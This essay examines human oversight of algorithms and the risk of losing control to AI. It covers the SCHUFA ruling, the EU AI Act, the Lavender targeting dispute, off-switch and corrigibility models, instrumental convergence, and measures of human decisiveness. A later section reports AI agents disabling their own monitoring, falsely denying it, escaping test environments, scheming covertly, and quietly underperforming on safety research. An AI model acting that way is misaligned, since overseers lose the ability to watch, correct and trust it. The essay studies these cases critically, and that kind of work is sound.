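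In the case behind the SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21), a lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked the agency to explain the score. It outlined its method but kept secret how it weighted each factor, and argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

On 7 December 2023 the court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision, if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender didn't know how the agency had calculated the score,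 and the agency could say it hadn't made a decision.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority, but much of the real authority lay with the score. Under the ruling, a court now has to ask how far the outcome depends on the score as well as who had the right to decide. When the score counts as the decision, it is lawful only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person must also have safeguards, which for a contract or consent include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

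The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and the cases above show how hard that would be. A 95% agreement rate could arise because officials rely strongly on the algorithm or because they independently reach the same answers. Kentucky's judges rejected most recommendations, yet the recommendations still raised lenient decisions by half. A court that looked only at override rates could therefore misjudge the algorithm's influence in both cases. It would be better to compare officials' decisions with and without the score, much as Albright did for judges and recommendations.

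The SCHUFA ruling does not directly govern VioGén or most of RisCanvi's work. Police and prisons in the EU process the kind of data these tools use under a separate directive, which has a similar rule on automated decisions but lets national law authorise them. A Spanish court could apply the same reasoning, but the ruling doesn't require it to.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of human overseers

The GDPR's rule applies when a machine has in effect decided. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent that from happening unnoticed. It covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many tools for credit scoring, policing and courts. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

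- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

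These articles require the conditions for good oversight, but they set no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. A supplier could warn users about automation bias and provide a clear override button, and its customers might still approve every recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent the bias.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems they already use comply. Castillo Ocaranza notes that the Act classes RisCanvi as high-risk. It is less certain that the Act covers VioGén, because the Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs and, according to the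 2025 protocol, VioGén uses no machine learning.

Martínez Cristóbal concludes that the Act's oversight duty is ineffective in practice. His evidence can't show this, because the duty was delayed and the offices he describes did not yet have to comply. It does show what the duty will have to change. Staff lacked the time to review each file, the technical knowledge to interpret a probability, and their superiors' support when they disagreed with the software. The text of Article 26 addresses all three problems, but complying would require public bodies to spend money on staff whom they may have bought the software to replace.

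### Does a duty of oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and argued that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, as the policies ask them to. Second, the policies do harm by giving a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm because a person will be checking it, and if the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

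Experiments from other fields support the first part of his argument. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and most overrides in Bauer and colleagues' investment game made decisions worse. Virginia's judges overrode the tool freely, but public safety did not measurably improve. Evidently, people can be allowed to overrule a machine without being able to tell when it is wrong.

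But Green's standard assumes that overseers are there to correct errors. Virginia's judges were also being lenient towards the young, a value the score left out, and that leniency would count as failure if measured by reoffending. Legislators could have written this value into the tool instead, which would have applied it more consistently. Until someone does, it may affect decisions only through officials who can reject the tool's recommendation.

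Another reply is that a weak safeguard may be better than none, since a person contesting a decision needs someone with the power to change it. Green's proposal would keep oversight, but before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would also have to be able to review and approve the plan. For VioGén, this could mean testing whether officers notice planted cases in which the risk level is clearly too low.

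Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants the software would also design the test, and public reviewers may find the evidence as hard to interpret as RisCanvi's audit. Still, unlike Article 14, the proposal would require proof that a typical overseer can do the job. Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to assess. Testing it would require evidence that the rules led agencies to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have rejected, which his survey of policies can't provide.

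### Target recommendations in Gaza

The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The best-known dispute about human review in war concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and officers said they used that time mainly to check that the target was a man. They said the army had approved this use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct.

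The army disputed the account in a statement to The Guardian, denying that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

The army and the officers disagree partly about what the software did, and outsiders can't settle that without access to it. Their accounts of review could both be true, because the army described the formal authority its directives set out, while the officers described who had real authority when they worked under pressure. The 20-second figure comes from individual recollection, so it may not be typical, and no public record shows how long reviews took on average.

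If the officers' account is accurate, commanders decided on the transfer and only partly drifted into it, because they approved the list's use after a test. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people should not have been on the list, and checking that a target was male would have removed almost none of them.

A lack of staff alone would not explain such short reviews. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly a month of ordinary working weeks for 40 officers. Even ten minutes may be far too little to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group, and properly investigating every name might have been impossible during the war. In that case, the army could have kept human judgement in the process only by attacking fewer people.

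## Whether the assistant would seek control itself

In the cases so far, people gave decisions away by clicking through prompts or following a protocol. An AI could also take over decisions that nobody gave it. An obvious safeguard is to switch it off. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. That works only if the machine lets people turn it off, so much depends on its deference, meaning its readiness to let a person approve, correct or stop its actions.

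### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to defer to a person. In the paper's model, a robot considering an action can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims only to do what is best for her, but it is unsure what that is.

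If she always judges correctly, the robot loses nothing by waiting, because she allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. If the robot is also unsure which it would be, waiting is strictly better, because it learns from her answer. The robot can gain by waiting only if it treats her veto as information, rather than as a random event like a lightning strike.

Real people make mistakes, which changes the result. Suppose the imaginary hospital's bed software is considering moving several patients between wards overnight. The move is worth +10 to the hospital with probability q, which is at least one half, and −10 otherwise. Doing nothing is worth 0. The bed manager misjudges a proposal with probability p. If the software acts without asking, the expected value is

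10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

If it asks, the hospital gains 10 when the move is good and she approves it, and loses 10 when the move is bad and she approves it by mistake. The expected value is then

10q(1 − p) − 10(1 − q)p = 10q − 10p.

Asking is better only when p is below 1 − q, that is, when the manager is wrong less often than the software would be.

| Software's confidence that the move is good (q) | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a manager who errs 10% of the time | Asking pays if she errs less than |
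|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

A helpful machine thus loses its reason to defer as it grows more confident, even if its only aim is to help. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal checks less as her adviser improves, and here the adviser also has less reason to submit to a check. Each effect can strengthen the other. If the manager's error rate rises from 4% to 10% because she is out of practice, the value of asking her falls from 9.1 to 8.5 for software that is 95% confident. Acting without asking is still worth 9, so the software goes from having a slight reason to ask her to having a reason not to.

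In the example, a good move gains as much as a bad move loses, which makes the case for deference look weaker than it often is. If the hospital lost 100 instead of 10 from a bad move, acting at 95% confidence would be worth 4.5, and asking the manager who errs 10% of the time would be worth about 8. A machine that takes serious harm into account therefore has a reason to ask even when it is fairly sure.

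A machine also has no reason to avoid asking someone who approves everything, because asking only delays what it would have done anyway. Even if an AI always asks permission and defers completely, the person may therefore have almost no real authority.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic kind of human error, in which the person errs mostly when little is at stake. They let the robot's estimate of the action's value, U, follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is then

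σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) measures how strongly her decision responds to that value. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, and the second is the value that would be lost if her interference were random. The second term can be larger, which is why, in the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

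Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine doubt everything, because such a machine would be of little use. In simulations, a robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. This is discouraging for strategic decisions, which often have many options.

The model also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work by Garber and colleagues in which private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. Hospital software that reads every patient's record has much information that the manager lacks. The model makes an even larger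 assumption, that the machine is already trying to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem in its own right.

### Obedience and misplaced confidence

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders. The robot doesn't know how much its owner cares about each feature of an outcome, so it infers this from her orders. The paper proves that if she is not perfectly rational, the best robot of this kind serves her better than one that always obeys. It does so by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more about her, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

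Disobedience eventually brings a larger gain if the owner makes more mistakes, but the gain takes longer to appear because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

This assumes that the robot has the right model of its owner. In simulations, robots whose models left out some of the features their owners cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. For example, if the bed manager orders a single room for a patient who is afraid of sharing, software with no field for fear will treat a good order as a mistake. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many possible reasons for an order to one with too few.

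Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. For an initial period, the robot obeys every order and records whether it would have chosen the same action after learning from that order alone. If it has a good model and a sensible way of learning, the two actions should nearly always match. Frequent mismatches suggest that the model is missing something, so the robot should keep obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

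In the worked example, suppose the bed software puts q at 95% when it is really 60%, and the manager errs 10% of the time. The software acts without asking because it expects acting to be worth 9 and asking 8.5. In fact acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 5, so the hospital loses 3 when the software expected it to gain 0.5. If the software always had to ask, the hospital would lose 0.5 whenever the confidence was justified and gain 3 whenever it was misplaced in this way. The rule would benefit the hospital overall if the confidence was misplaced in more than about one case in seven. The software's estimate is 95% in both kinds of case, so it can't use that estimate to tell them apart.

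### Why most goals might favour keeping influence

Milli and colleagues' robot is trying to serve its owner, but an AI with a different aim could have a simpler reason to resist its owner. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine would tend to protect itself even if survival were not one of its goals, because it could not finish its task after a shutdown. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point by observing that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

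The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012. Some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a very wide range of final goals, so he expected many intelligent agents to pursue them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists survival, resources, information and the protection of existing goals among the usual examples, and suggests that many of them are forms of power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies the argument to oversight by treating a human's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI, almost whatever its goal.

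Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down for good or keep running and settle in one of 99 other states. If each of the 100 states is equally likely to be the one it values most, it prefers shutdown only 1% of the time. They proved that, for a much more general class of problems, keeping more options open tends to be the better choice under most ways of assigning values to states.

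Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that such counting is a poor guide to how a real agent will behave. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with 1,000 permanent, harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, then by the same counting it would choose one of these about 91% of the time. Designers would therefore have an easy remedy, unless a sensible agent would treat the 1,000 states as much the same, in which case the number of states does not predict its choices well. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it might have done if those values were shuffled.

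Training doesn't choose values at random, but it may favour some that nobody intended. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, published by If Anyone Builds It as an online supplement to a book about AI risk, argues that AIs become more driven as companies train them to be more effective. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks although neither its users nor its engineers wanted it to. The example shows that training can reward results over what people intended, but cheating on programming tasks is quite different from seeking influence.

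Thorstad's broader objection is that an argument for catastrophe has to show that AIs would want power enough to disempower humanity to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks systems that understand human morality as well as language models do are unlikely to go that far. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible reasons, though an answer in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent will do while carrying out a task.

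This objection is much stronger against predictions of sudden catastrophe than against the drift argument. A clerk who would never rob a bank might still leave an awkward option out of a memo. Bed-management software that hid a few free beds to protect its schedule would gain a little influence and do little harm to anyone, but many such steps could add up. A defender of the drift argument still has to show that AIs tend to take those steps.

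Tarsney's results suggest that theory alone can't show that an assistant would seek control. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but he also proves that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power unless one knows what it ultimately wants. For example, hospital software might have to choose between more influence over beds and more influence over operating theatres, and neither would clearly give it more power. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

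An assistant might also gain influence by giving good advice. *Tools want to become agents*, an online essay, points out that when people ask a capable tool for the best plan, the tool is one of the resources the plan can use. The best plan may be to let it act, or to consult it often and always follow its advice. One commenter replied that Google Maps does not send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells, and that people can tell a tool to do a limited task and stop. The essay's defence is that even if a tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan can still turn it into an agent. A hospital that asked its software how to reduce delays might learn that the main cause was waiting for the manager's approval. That answer could be accurate, and the software could give it without any desire for power.

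### Building machines that accept correction

A machine that defers to people only when it calculates that it should may fail to defer when it is wrongly confident or has the wrong aim, which is when people most need it to. Research on corrigibility tries to build systems that accept correction whatever they believe. Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015 and showed how hard it is to write down a goal that would make a system behave this way.

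Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to a machine. If shutdown is worth less than 10, the machine has a reason to block its off switch, and if shutdown is worth more, it has a reason to get people to press the switch. At exactly 10 the machine is indifferent, so it has no reason to keep the switch working. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), designers instead want an agent that people can turn off safely, that neither blocks nor forces a shutdown, and that still pursues its objectives effectively the rest of the time.

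Designers can try to keep deference out of the trade-off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of separate values can guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game where the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. *The Oversight Game* calls this kind of framework lexicographic, meaning that the AI compares options on a higher-ranked value first and considers a lower one only to break ties. No amount of success at the task could then compensate for disabling the switch. But the AI would also accept correction from a person with bad aims, so corrigibility does not guarantee good results.

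Accepting shutdown is also not enough to keep people in control. *Corrigibility Transformation* cites a requirement from Carey and Everitt (2023) that an AI keep people informed enough to ask for a shutdown when they would benefit from one. An assistant that stopped whenever its user told it to, but chose everything she saw, could still have most of the real authority. The paper presents a way to add acceptance of shutdown to any goal, but relies on the original goal to make the AI keep people informed.

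These proofs apply to simple models. In practice, companies train language models towards the behaviour they want, and the training may not carry over to new situations. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When it was placed where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects this kind of failure to become less likely as systems grow more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. *The Veto Variable* concedes that its conjecture holds only if selecting AIs for corrigibility fails to generalise in this way.

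### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Since 2025, developers have published evidence of models acting against their instructions. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Apollo Research looked for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time and o4-mini 8.7%. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the models then in public use could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming.

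A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI found that the agents had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks and entered other organisations' systems. In a commentary that month on problems OpenAI had disclosed, the newsletter thezvi described models circumventing restrictions to complete a task as showing early forms of instrumental convergence. That is a fair description of agents treating a restriction as an obstacle, but it doesn't establish that they wanted to keep any influence after the task ended.

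Two smaller incidents in October are closer to the everyday work of an assistant. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI had told one agent not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat. The agent later took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Another agent was moving a program and removed its safety monitor to match existing code, then told the user it had not removed it. OpenAI found that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

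OpenAI said it did not have a "satisfying explanation" for why its AI agents weakened an internal monitoring system. The agents may have been overzealous in following instructions, which the company calls "benign" over-persistence. It was testing another possibility, that its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

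The two explanations predict different patterns. An overzealous agent should remove harmless components about as readily as monitors, whereas an agent that tends to avoid monitoring should conclude that it has permission more often when a monitor is involved. The published cases can't show which explanation is right, because a company that searches for disabled monitors will mostly find disabled monitors. The false denial looks more suspicious, but an agent can also misreport its own work by mistake. Under either explanation, an agent decided without authorization how closely people could watch it.

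In November, OpenAI reported that an agent could also influence research by doing worse work without admitting it. The newsletter thezvi explains in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the sessions in which researchers had first noticed the problem.

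Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly. An open refusal lets the user argue, change the task or ask someone else. If the assistant quietly does worse instead, it has in effect made that decision for her, even if it has no wish for power, and she may abandon a good line of research because the results look poor.

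### Putting human control above the task

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and that any violation of the code counts as a failure. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that they must not expand their own goals or hide their reasoning from reviewers. If a model can complete a task only by breaking a rule, it should fail the task.

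In the worked example, such a code would make the bed software ask the manager even when it was 95% confident. The hospital would lose some value whenever the software's confidence was justified, but it would be protected when it wasn't. Microsoft accepts a similar trade-off. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%* quotes the draft as putting usefulness and safety first "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability".

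The code also has to specify which people are in control. Its absolute constraints come first, followed by the policies of the organisation that deploys the model and then the preferences of the individual user. The bed manager's assistant would therefore defer to her only within limits set by Microsoft and the hospital. That may be sensible, but it means an AI can respect human control while giving its user little control.

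Nobody can yet tell how well the code works. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft was not yet training models on it and planned to revise it after a six-week consultation and use it from 2027. OpenAI's work with Apollo gives some reason for optimism. The researchers trained models to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting, and covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may have come from models detecting that they were being tested.

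A written rule also helps only if the model recognises when it applies. In October, OpenAI's agents considered whether to preserve monitoring and still read ordinary instructions as permission to weaken it. A model trained on Microsoft's code could misread an instruction in the same way. OpenAI is also making monitoring harder for its models to disable, a response that depends less on the models' judgement.

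## How to tell delegation from loss of control

An AI that always accepts correction can still end up making most of the decisions, because people may rarely correct it. The fourth premise of the loss-of-control argument is that people would then lose control of the future. But people already leave most decisions to others and stay in control. Airline passengers make none of the decisions that keep the plane in the air. A minister sees very few of the decisions that civil servants make in her name, and shareholders leave nearly everything to a chief executive. AI Impacts observes that owners of far superior software have generally kept control too.

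AI Impacts also quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagines a case in which delegation is much more dangerous. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it until he grows up. The company's wealth attracts many applicants, and he has no adult friends to advise him. He can't tell from interviews, work trials and references which applicants have his interests at heart and which only seem reasonable. He delegates no more than shareholders do, and like them he can choose the manager. But he can't judge whether the manager is serving him, so the choice gives him little control.

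### Criteria for keeping control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for human control of machines such as weapons and self-driving cars. It argues that a person's presence is not enough, since she may only be pressing a button whenever a light comes on. It also argues that she does not have to make each decision at the last moment, because people can control a system from a distance and in advance.

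Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. Good results don't prove that a system meets this condition. They describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies in new photographs without a mistake. It relied on the snow that most of the wolves were standing in, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

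Bed software could fail in the same way. Suppose the hospital favours short stays in winter because influenza patients need the beds. If the software still schedules short stays in June, when that need has passed, it was never responding to the hospital's reason, even though its winter schedules were what the board wanted. The board can test for this by changing a priority and checking whether the schedules change.

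Some reasons for an action are immediate, while others are part of a broader plan. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a self-driving car that slows, merges and gives way correctly but ignores the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. An AI assistant could likewise follow all its operational instructions but miss the strategy behind them.

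The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system both to understand what it can do and to know that others may hold her responsible for it. A weapon fails this condition if its programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then has meaningful control of it, even if everyone means well. People can also do their part ahead of time. Pilots normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, so they have to check beforehand, or have others check, that the aircraft will let them do what they should.

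Control in this sense doesn't guarantee good results or control by the user. A commander who knows that a weapon can't follow the laws of war, and uses it to carry out an unlawful attack, is still in control of it. A system can meet the tracking condition by following the reasons of its designers or legislators, as a self-driving car does when it obeys a speed limit that its passenger would ignore.

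Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that reasons do not always favour a single option. Suppose the hospital can afford either a hip surgeon or a dementia nurse, and the board's reasons favour neither. If the software recommends the surgeon, its advice fits everything the board cares about, but so would a recommendation to hire the nurse. The tracking condition therefore can't show that the software has made a strategic choice. If the software breaks every such tie in favour of surgery, the hospital's character will gradually change even though no single decision goes against the board's wishes. A board that wants to make these choices itself needs software that reports ties instead of breaking them.

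Kozlovski adds that the framework deliberately leaves open how much a person has to understand, which could range from a system's usual behaviour to its inner logic. Few managers know the inner logic of their human staff either. To keep control, a person probably only needs to know when a system is likely to go wrong and be able to tell when it has.

Neither condition explicitly requires that people can dismiss the system. Without that power, they depend on its continuing to respond to their reasons, much as a child depends on a kind guardian. A fuller test of whether people have kept control of a delegated decision has four parts:

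- outcomes change when their reasons change
- someone on their side understands the delegate well enough to notice if this stops
- they can revoke the delegation
- they can replace the delegate or do the work themselves

| Who delegates | Do outcomes follow their reasons? | Who would notice if they stopped? | Can they revoke and replace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers, to a pilot | Yes, the plane goes where they booked | Air traffic controllers, inspectors and other pilots | Not in mid-air, but they can choose another airline next time |
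| Shareholders, to a chief executive | Mostly, through targets and pay | Directors and auditors | Yes, by a vote |
| The child, to his manager | Only if he was lucky | Nobody on his side | Perhaps in law, but he couldn't pick a better one |
| The hospital, to its bed software | On beds, but not on the geriatric ward's budget | The bed manager, while she still knows the wards | Yes, while staff can still write schedules |

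Passengers know little about flying and can't overrule the pilot. They keep enough control because other people inspect aircraft, license pilots and investigate crashes. Whether people stay in control when they delegate to AI may therefore depend as much on institutions like these as on their own skill.

### Delegating to something that isn't a colleague

Managers can safely leave human subordinates alone for long periods. In the usual method, which Baum and colleagues trace to the management writer Peter Drucker, the manager sets goals and limits, stays out of the work, and then assesses the results. This works partly because subordinates have absorbed the organisation's purposes through training and daily contact. A manager can also ask whether they understand why something matters, and correct them if they don't.

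Baum and colleagues argue that people can't rely on any of this with an AI agent. A language model may explain very well why confidentiality matters, but that doesn't guarantee how it will behave later, so people have to write down their distant reasons in advance. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each reply, she gains nothing from having it, and if she only reviews monthly patterns, she will find out too late that it sent unpublished results to a journalist. They propose that she give it a "normative agenda" of rules, values and situations in which it must consult her, then read its logs and revise the agenda.

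This moves her work to before and after the agent acts, when she has time to think. But the agenda can fail if she leaves something out, if the system misinterprets or doesn't follow it, or if she inspects the results badly. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that it may give her only an illusion of control. Inspection looks like the weakest point because reading logs takes the same sustained attention that people failed to give permission prompts.

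### The mayors of the palace

In the early medieval kingdom of the Franks, officials who served the king came to replace him. The king appointed one of the most powerful nobles as mayor of the palace, to manage the royal household. During the second half of the seventh century, the mayors began to make the real decisions. The last Merovingian kings sat on the throne, listened to ambassadors and gave them answers that the mayor had suggested or dictated. They had one small estate and an allowance that the mayor could withhold. In 751 the mayor Pepin the Short deposed King Childeric III, with the pope's approval, and became king himself.

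The best-known description of these kings comes from the court of the dynasty that replaced them, so it may exaggerate their weakness. Still, they kept their formal authority long after losing most of their real power. Pepin's grandfather won a battle in 687 that made his family dominant, 64 years before Pepin took the crown. Anyone who watched only for a change of king would have noticed the loss of control two generations late. Pepin's father even ruled for his last four years without putting a new king on the throne.

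Several of the conditions that weakened the kings could also arise with AI. The mayor controlled what the king said to outsiders, as an assistant can when it drafts every reply. One family came to hold the office, which made the mayor hard to replace. An AI system would also be hard to replace in a hospital that has only one possible supplier and no staff trained to do the system's work. The king also depended on the mayor for his income. An AI assistant doesn't normally control its owner's money, but the owner's income may depend on its work.

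The mayors also had soldiers, land and heirs, and they fought for power. An AI to which people hand over decisions needs none of these, so the Frankish case is a poor model of drift. It is a better model of an assistant that takes control, or of a supplier that uses its software to gain influence. An AI also wouldn't need to take the title. People might keep their formal authority indefinitely, with no event like the mayor becoming king in 751 to make the loss obvious. However, a hospital can copy its software and test the copy on invented cases, which a king couldn't do with his mayor.

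### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure the loss of control in collective decisions. Their report for the American research organisation RAND, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

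Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They describe three ways people lose influence: fewer people may take part in decisions, AI systems may start taking part in them, or AI may control the agenda by shaping which alternatives people see.

A committee of five that decides by majority vote shows how the counting works. Any three members are decisive, and there are ten ways to choose three members from five. If AI systems hold k of the seats, and k is no more than three, the number of minimal coalitions made up entirely of people is

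(5 − k)(4 − k)(3 − k)/6.

| AI seats | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first AI seat carries only a fifth of the votes, but it cuts the number of possible three-person majorities from ten to four. With two AI seats, people still hold a majority, but they can pass a decision without an AI's vote only if all three agree. With three AI seats, people cannot pass anything without an AI's vote, and the AIs can decide everything if they vote together.

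Giving AIs a third seat also makes the arrangement harder to reverse. If the committee controls its own membership, three people can vote off two AIs. Once AIs hold three seats, the two remaining people would need the support of an AI, or of an outside body with the power to change the rules, such as the hospital's owners.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as the military and critical infrastructure. How participation is measured makes a large difference. Requiring people to hold most of the seats would allow two AI members on this committee, while requiring at least half the minimal coalitions to be all-human would allow none.

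Removing people has a different effect from adding AIs. If the hospital cuts the committee to three people and automates the rest of their work, there are three minimal coalitions, each made up of two people. Every coalition is still human, but two people can now decide what used to take three. Measuring only human composition would not show this change, which is a good reason to track coalition size too.

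In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This could describe a takeover by AI, but also a human dictatorship or a committee that acts only when all five members agree, because the whole committee is then the only decisive coalition. Anyone who uses the end state as a warning therefore has to check who belongs to that coalition.

Counting seats also misses agenda control unless the count includes whoever lists the options. Suppose all five members are people, but they can vote only on proposals that an AI has listed. An option then passes only if the AI lists it and three people vote for it, so no coalition of people can adopt an option without the AI. If every member could also add proposals, any of the ten possible coalitions of three people could adopt an option without the AI, at least if the members can think of it themselves.

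The model works best where AI has a formal role. If an AI votes exactly as an absent member has instructed, the model would count an AI seat, even though the AI is only her proxy. It would also count five human seats when five people always follow the same AI's advice. The bed manager decides alone, so the model would show the same coalition before and after she stopped reading the schedules.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave a state in which AIs hold power. The AIs would have to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complex. Only the first reason depends on AIs holding power, so an organisation could lose the practical ability to stop relying on AI even if no AI has a vote in its decisions.

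### What the indicators can show

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI handles one task or many. An organisation should also record who sets the options and whether its staff can still work without the system. None of these indicators is reliable by itself, and the override rate is especially easy to misread.

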